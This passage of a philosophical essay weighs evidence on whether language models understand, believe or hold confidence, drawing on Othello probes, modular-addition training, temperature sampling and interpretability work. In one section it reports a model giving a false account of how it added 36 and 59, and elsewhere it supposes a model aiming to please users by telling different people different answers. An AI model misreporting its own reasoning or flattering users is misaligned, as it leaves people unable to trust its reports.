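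The experiment has some weaknesses. Under the strict definition, a single wrong answer shows that a model's interpretation is incorrect, but a poet who miscounts a syllable still knows what a haiku is. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, but they support this with examples and did not test people on the same tasks. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages may not describe later ones. Regardless of the percentages, an exam designed for people measures understanding in a model only if the model's possible misunderstandings are like ours.

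### Behaviour as evidence of processes

Bonard (2024), in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, proposes a way of using behavioural tests that a defender of psychologism could accept. He starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's theory that people communicate by recognising what others openly intend to convey. Suppose Adrien asks whether Joe brought beer to the party, and Pauline answers, "He forgot his wallet." Adrien infers that there is no beer, although Pauline has not said so, because he expects her answer to be relevant. Communicating in this way requires certain mental abilities, such as recognising intentions.

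In Bonard's method, researchers first use the best theory of communication to list the abilities that communication requires, then find or design experiments that test for each ability, and finally run those experiments on a machine. If the machine does as well as people, this is evidence that it has the abilities. The method doesn't require anyone to understand the machine's inner workings, just as we didn't have to understand the brain to know that people communicate. Bonard calls his method functionalist because he takes the abilities to be internal states with certain causes and effects, and uses behaviour only to detect them.

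One difficulty is that a machine can pass a test by using a shortcut. A program that seems to recognise cows in photographs may have learnt to recognise the grass behind them, and it then fails on a cow standing elsewhere. BERT, an early language model, seemed to match people on a standard test of language understanding. It did much worse when researchers changed the wording slightly, because it had been relying on key words that happened to occur with the right answers. Researchers can guard against this by testing models on material that differs systematically from their training text. A behaviourist would also want such tests, since a shortcut that fails on new cases is a defect in the model's behaviour.

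The look-up machine is a harder problem because its behaviour has no such defect. Bonard answers that tests can be made more detailed, for example by measuring response times, eye movements and brain activity, until they detect the mechanisms between input and output. In one study he cites, researchers compared the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent words in language models with scans of people's brains as they read the same words, and found a marked similarity in structure.

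This answer works only if we count internal activity as behaviour. McDermott's table also stores the timing of each reply, so measuring response times would not expose it. A brain scan might expose it, but a scan isn't a behavioural test in the sense that Block and the behaviourists disputed. Bonard could give a better answer by borrowing from Shieber. We already know that no real model has room for Block's table, so behavioural tests only have to distinguish between the processes that a machine of realistic size could use, and varied tests can often do that.

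The method also depends on knowing what a test measures when a machine takes it. Psychologists validated their tests on people. If Mancoridis and colleagues are right, a model could pass these tests and still lack the abilities they detect in people. So Bonard's tests can provide evidence about a model's processes, but researchers need some independent knowledge of those processes to judge how strong the evidence is.

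### Inside the models

Some of the clearest evidence about internal processes comes from networks trained on a single narrow task. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an experiment with Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs on 64 squares. Researchers trained a language model on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The model learnt to produce legal moves. The researchers then trained a separate program, a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

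Even if a probe can recover the board from the model's activity, the model may not use a record of the board. Its activity might contain only the list of moves, and the probe might have learnt to work out the board from that. To check, researchers can change the activity that the probe reads so that it corresponds to a different board, and see whether the model then produces moves that are legal on that board. Goldstein and Levinstein take such experiments to show that the internal states affect what models produce. They also report that the model played just as well after an opening move that the researchers had left out of its training games.

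The functionalist objected that the look-up machine has no separate states that combine to produce its replies. In the Othello model, the state for one square can combine with many arrangements of the others, and changing it affects which moves the model makes. So a network trained only to continue sequences can have the kind of structure that Block's machine lacks. But an ordinary chess program also keeps a record of its board, and few people would say that it therefore has beliefs. The experiment removes one reason to deny that language models think, but it is not a sufficient reason to say that they do.

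Another experiment reverses McDermott's procedure, which turned a working program into a table of answers. Researchers trained a network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so that five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. At first the network got every sum in its training set right but did badly on others, because it had memorised the answers. After much more training it developed a general method, began to get new sums right, and lost the memorised answers. Goldstein and Levinstein cite this result against the claim that models only memorise.

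The network answered the training sums correctly both before and after the change, so only testing it on new sums revealed the difference. A behaviourist can therefore welcome the experiment, since the general method gave the network a new capacity. The change would have been purely internal, as in McDermott's example, only if the training set had contained every possible sum.

Models trained on ordinary text seem to do arithmetic less tidily. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) attributes their success to a "bag of heuristics", or collection of rules of thumb, rather than one general procedure. The researchers classified individual units in the network by which sums they respond to. One unit, for example, responds according to the range the answer falls in and the pattern of its digits.

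*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, writing 5 and carrying the 1.

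A person who adds by an unusual method may still be adding, just as Block's two devices both multiply although only one converts the numbers to binary. The functionalist's criterion is whether each part of the process is used in many different sums. A unit that handles all pairs ending in 6 and 9 meets it, unlike an entry in the table of 10,000 answers. The model's method therefore lies between the rule and the table, and it would be chauvinist to dismiss it merely because schools teach another one. It would be fair to dismiss it if the rules of thumb covered only familiar sums and the model failed on the rest, which is again a question about behaviour.

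The model's false account of its method suggests that it learnt to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and did not get the explanation by inspecting what it had just done. We should therefore not rely on a model's description of its own thinking as evidence of how it thinks. The false account does not show that the model cannot add, because a person who had picked up a quick way of adding might make the same mistake.

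### Beliefs and degrees of confidence

Goldstein and Levinstein ask what interpretivists and representationalists should say about models' beliefs. A person who could act only by typing could still have beliefs and desires, so the fact that a model only produces text is not enough reason for an interpretivist to deny that it has them. Engineers have also connected some models to robot arms, and one such system fetched a bag of crisps from a counter when someone asked for it.

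Goldstein and Levinstein take a different problem more seriously. Small changes to a question can greatly change a model's answer, so it is hard to find a stable set of goals that its outputs serve. They suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent. An agent playing chess in one conversation would want to win, and would have no interest in a poem that another agent wrote in a different conversation. Alternatively, the model might have a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and might then give different people different answers without changing its beliefs.

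Both suggestions make the intentional stance less predictive. If each agent lasts for only one conversation, we have much less behaviour to infer its beliefs from, and less left to predict. And we could explain almost any output afterwards by saying that the model was trying to please. That explanation is useful only if someone can use it to predict which answers a model will give to which users. Goldstein and Levinstein find some evidence of planning in experiments where models played economic games, but they do not think it settles the matter.

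As for representationalism, Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence, from the Othello model among others, that models have internal states that represent the world. They are less sure that these states are beliefs, because they may not guide behaviour consistently across conversations. They still think the question is easier for representationalists to answer, since researchers can inspect everything in a model but not in a brain.

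Many researchers measure how confident a model is. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that these researchers usually mean literally that the model has a level of confidence. Researchers who want honest models worry that a model might merely imitate someone who reports suitable levels of confidence, and this worry makes sense only if the model could have its own level of confidence. Keeling and Street think models plausibly have such states, but find the evidence inconclusive.

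Part of the evidence that language models have beliefs comes from probes, which use a model's internal activity as it processes a sentence to predict, better than chance, whether the sentence is true. But a state can correlate with truth without being a belief. Keeling and Street point out that a probe would also succeed if it detected desires that happened to be stronger for true claims than for false ones. Even a state that resembles a belief may not come in degrees.

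They also doubt that the usual methods would measure a model's confidence if it had any. Suppose we want to know how sure a model is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. We could ask it for a percentage, but the program that picks tokens by lottery might pick a different percentage next time. We could ask a hundred times whether Fincher directed the film and count the answers. The result then depends partly on a setting called temperature, which the user controls. The network gives each possible token k a score xₖ, and the program converts the scores into probabilities by the formula

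pₖ = e^(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ e^(xᵢ/T)

where T is the temperature. If "Yes" has a score of 2, "No" has a score of 0 and there are no other options, the model will answer "Yes" about 88 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the figure is 98 per cent, and at 2 it is 73 per cent. A user cannot make the model more confident about film history by adjusting a dial.

Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature at which engineers trained the model, usually 1, and sampling from all the tokens. That would remove the distortion, but we would still need a reason to think that the frequency of an answer reflects the model's confidence in it. The remaining method is to read the probability of a word such as "True" directly from the network. This is the probability that a certain token comes next, and it is unclear how to infer from it the model's confidence in a claim about Fincher.

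David Chalmers has proposed a research programme that would need to solve such problems. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he asks how researchers could read a system's propositional attitudes from its internal workings. An ideal result would be "thought logging", a running record of what the system believes, wants and so on. Probes alone cannot provide this, because they do not show whether a state that carries information about Fincher is a belief, a desire or neither. Settling that requires psychosemantics, a theory of the conditions under which something has an attitude towards a given claim. Chalmers hopes that work on models will also help to improve such theories. But an interpretivist and a representationalist could examine the same network and write different logs, because they start from different theories.

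### Which findings depend on a criterion

A finding about a model should matter to every side of the debate if it changes what we can expect the model to do. This includes findings about its internal workings that help predict its behaviour in untested cases. The sides disagree only about whether an internal fact matters for any other reason.

| Finding | What every party can accept | What follows only on some criteria |
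|---|---|---|
| Models have far too little storage for Block's table | They do not converse by retrieving whole conversations | If they could reply sensibly to anything, Shieber's compact conception would count them as intelligent |
| Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for a person | It can imitate a certain kind of person for five minutes | It thinks, if thinking is just passing the test |
| Models misapplied concepts that they had defined | A correct definition is weak evidence that a model will use a concept correctly | They lack the concept, if having it requires using it without such errors |
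| The Othello model keeps track of each square | It can handle positions that it has not met before | It meets one of the functionalist's conditions for belief |
| A model adds by combining rules of thumb | Its answers may be unreliable where the rules do not apply | It does not add as we do, if adding requires the same steps |

Failures are easier to interpret than successes. If a model misapplies a concept in ordinary cases, a behaviourist will count this against it, and a functionalist will take it as a sign that the right internal states are missing. They need only agree that something irrelevant, such as an unclear question, did not cause the failure. When a model succeeds, the behaviourist can count the success itself in the model's favour, while the functionalist has to ask what produced it. As models make fewer mistakes, it will become harder to find evidence that counts against them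 on every criterion, and judgements about them will depend more on which criterion is correct.
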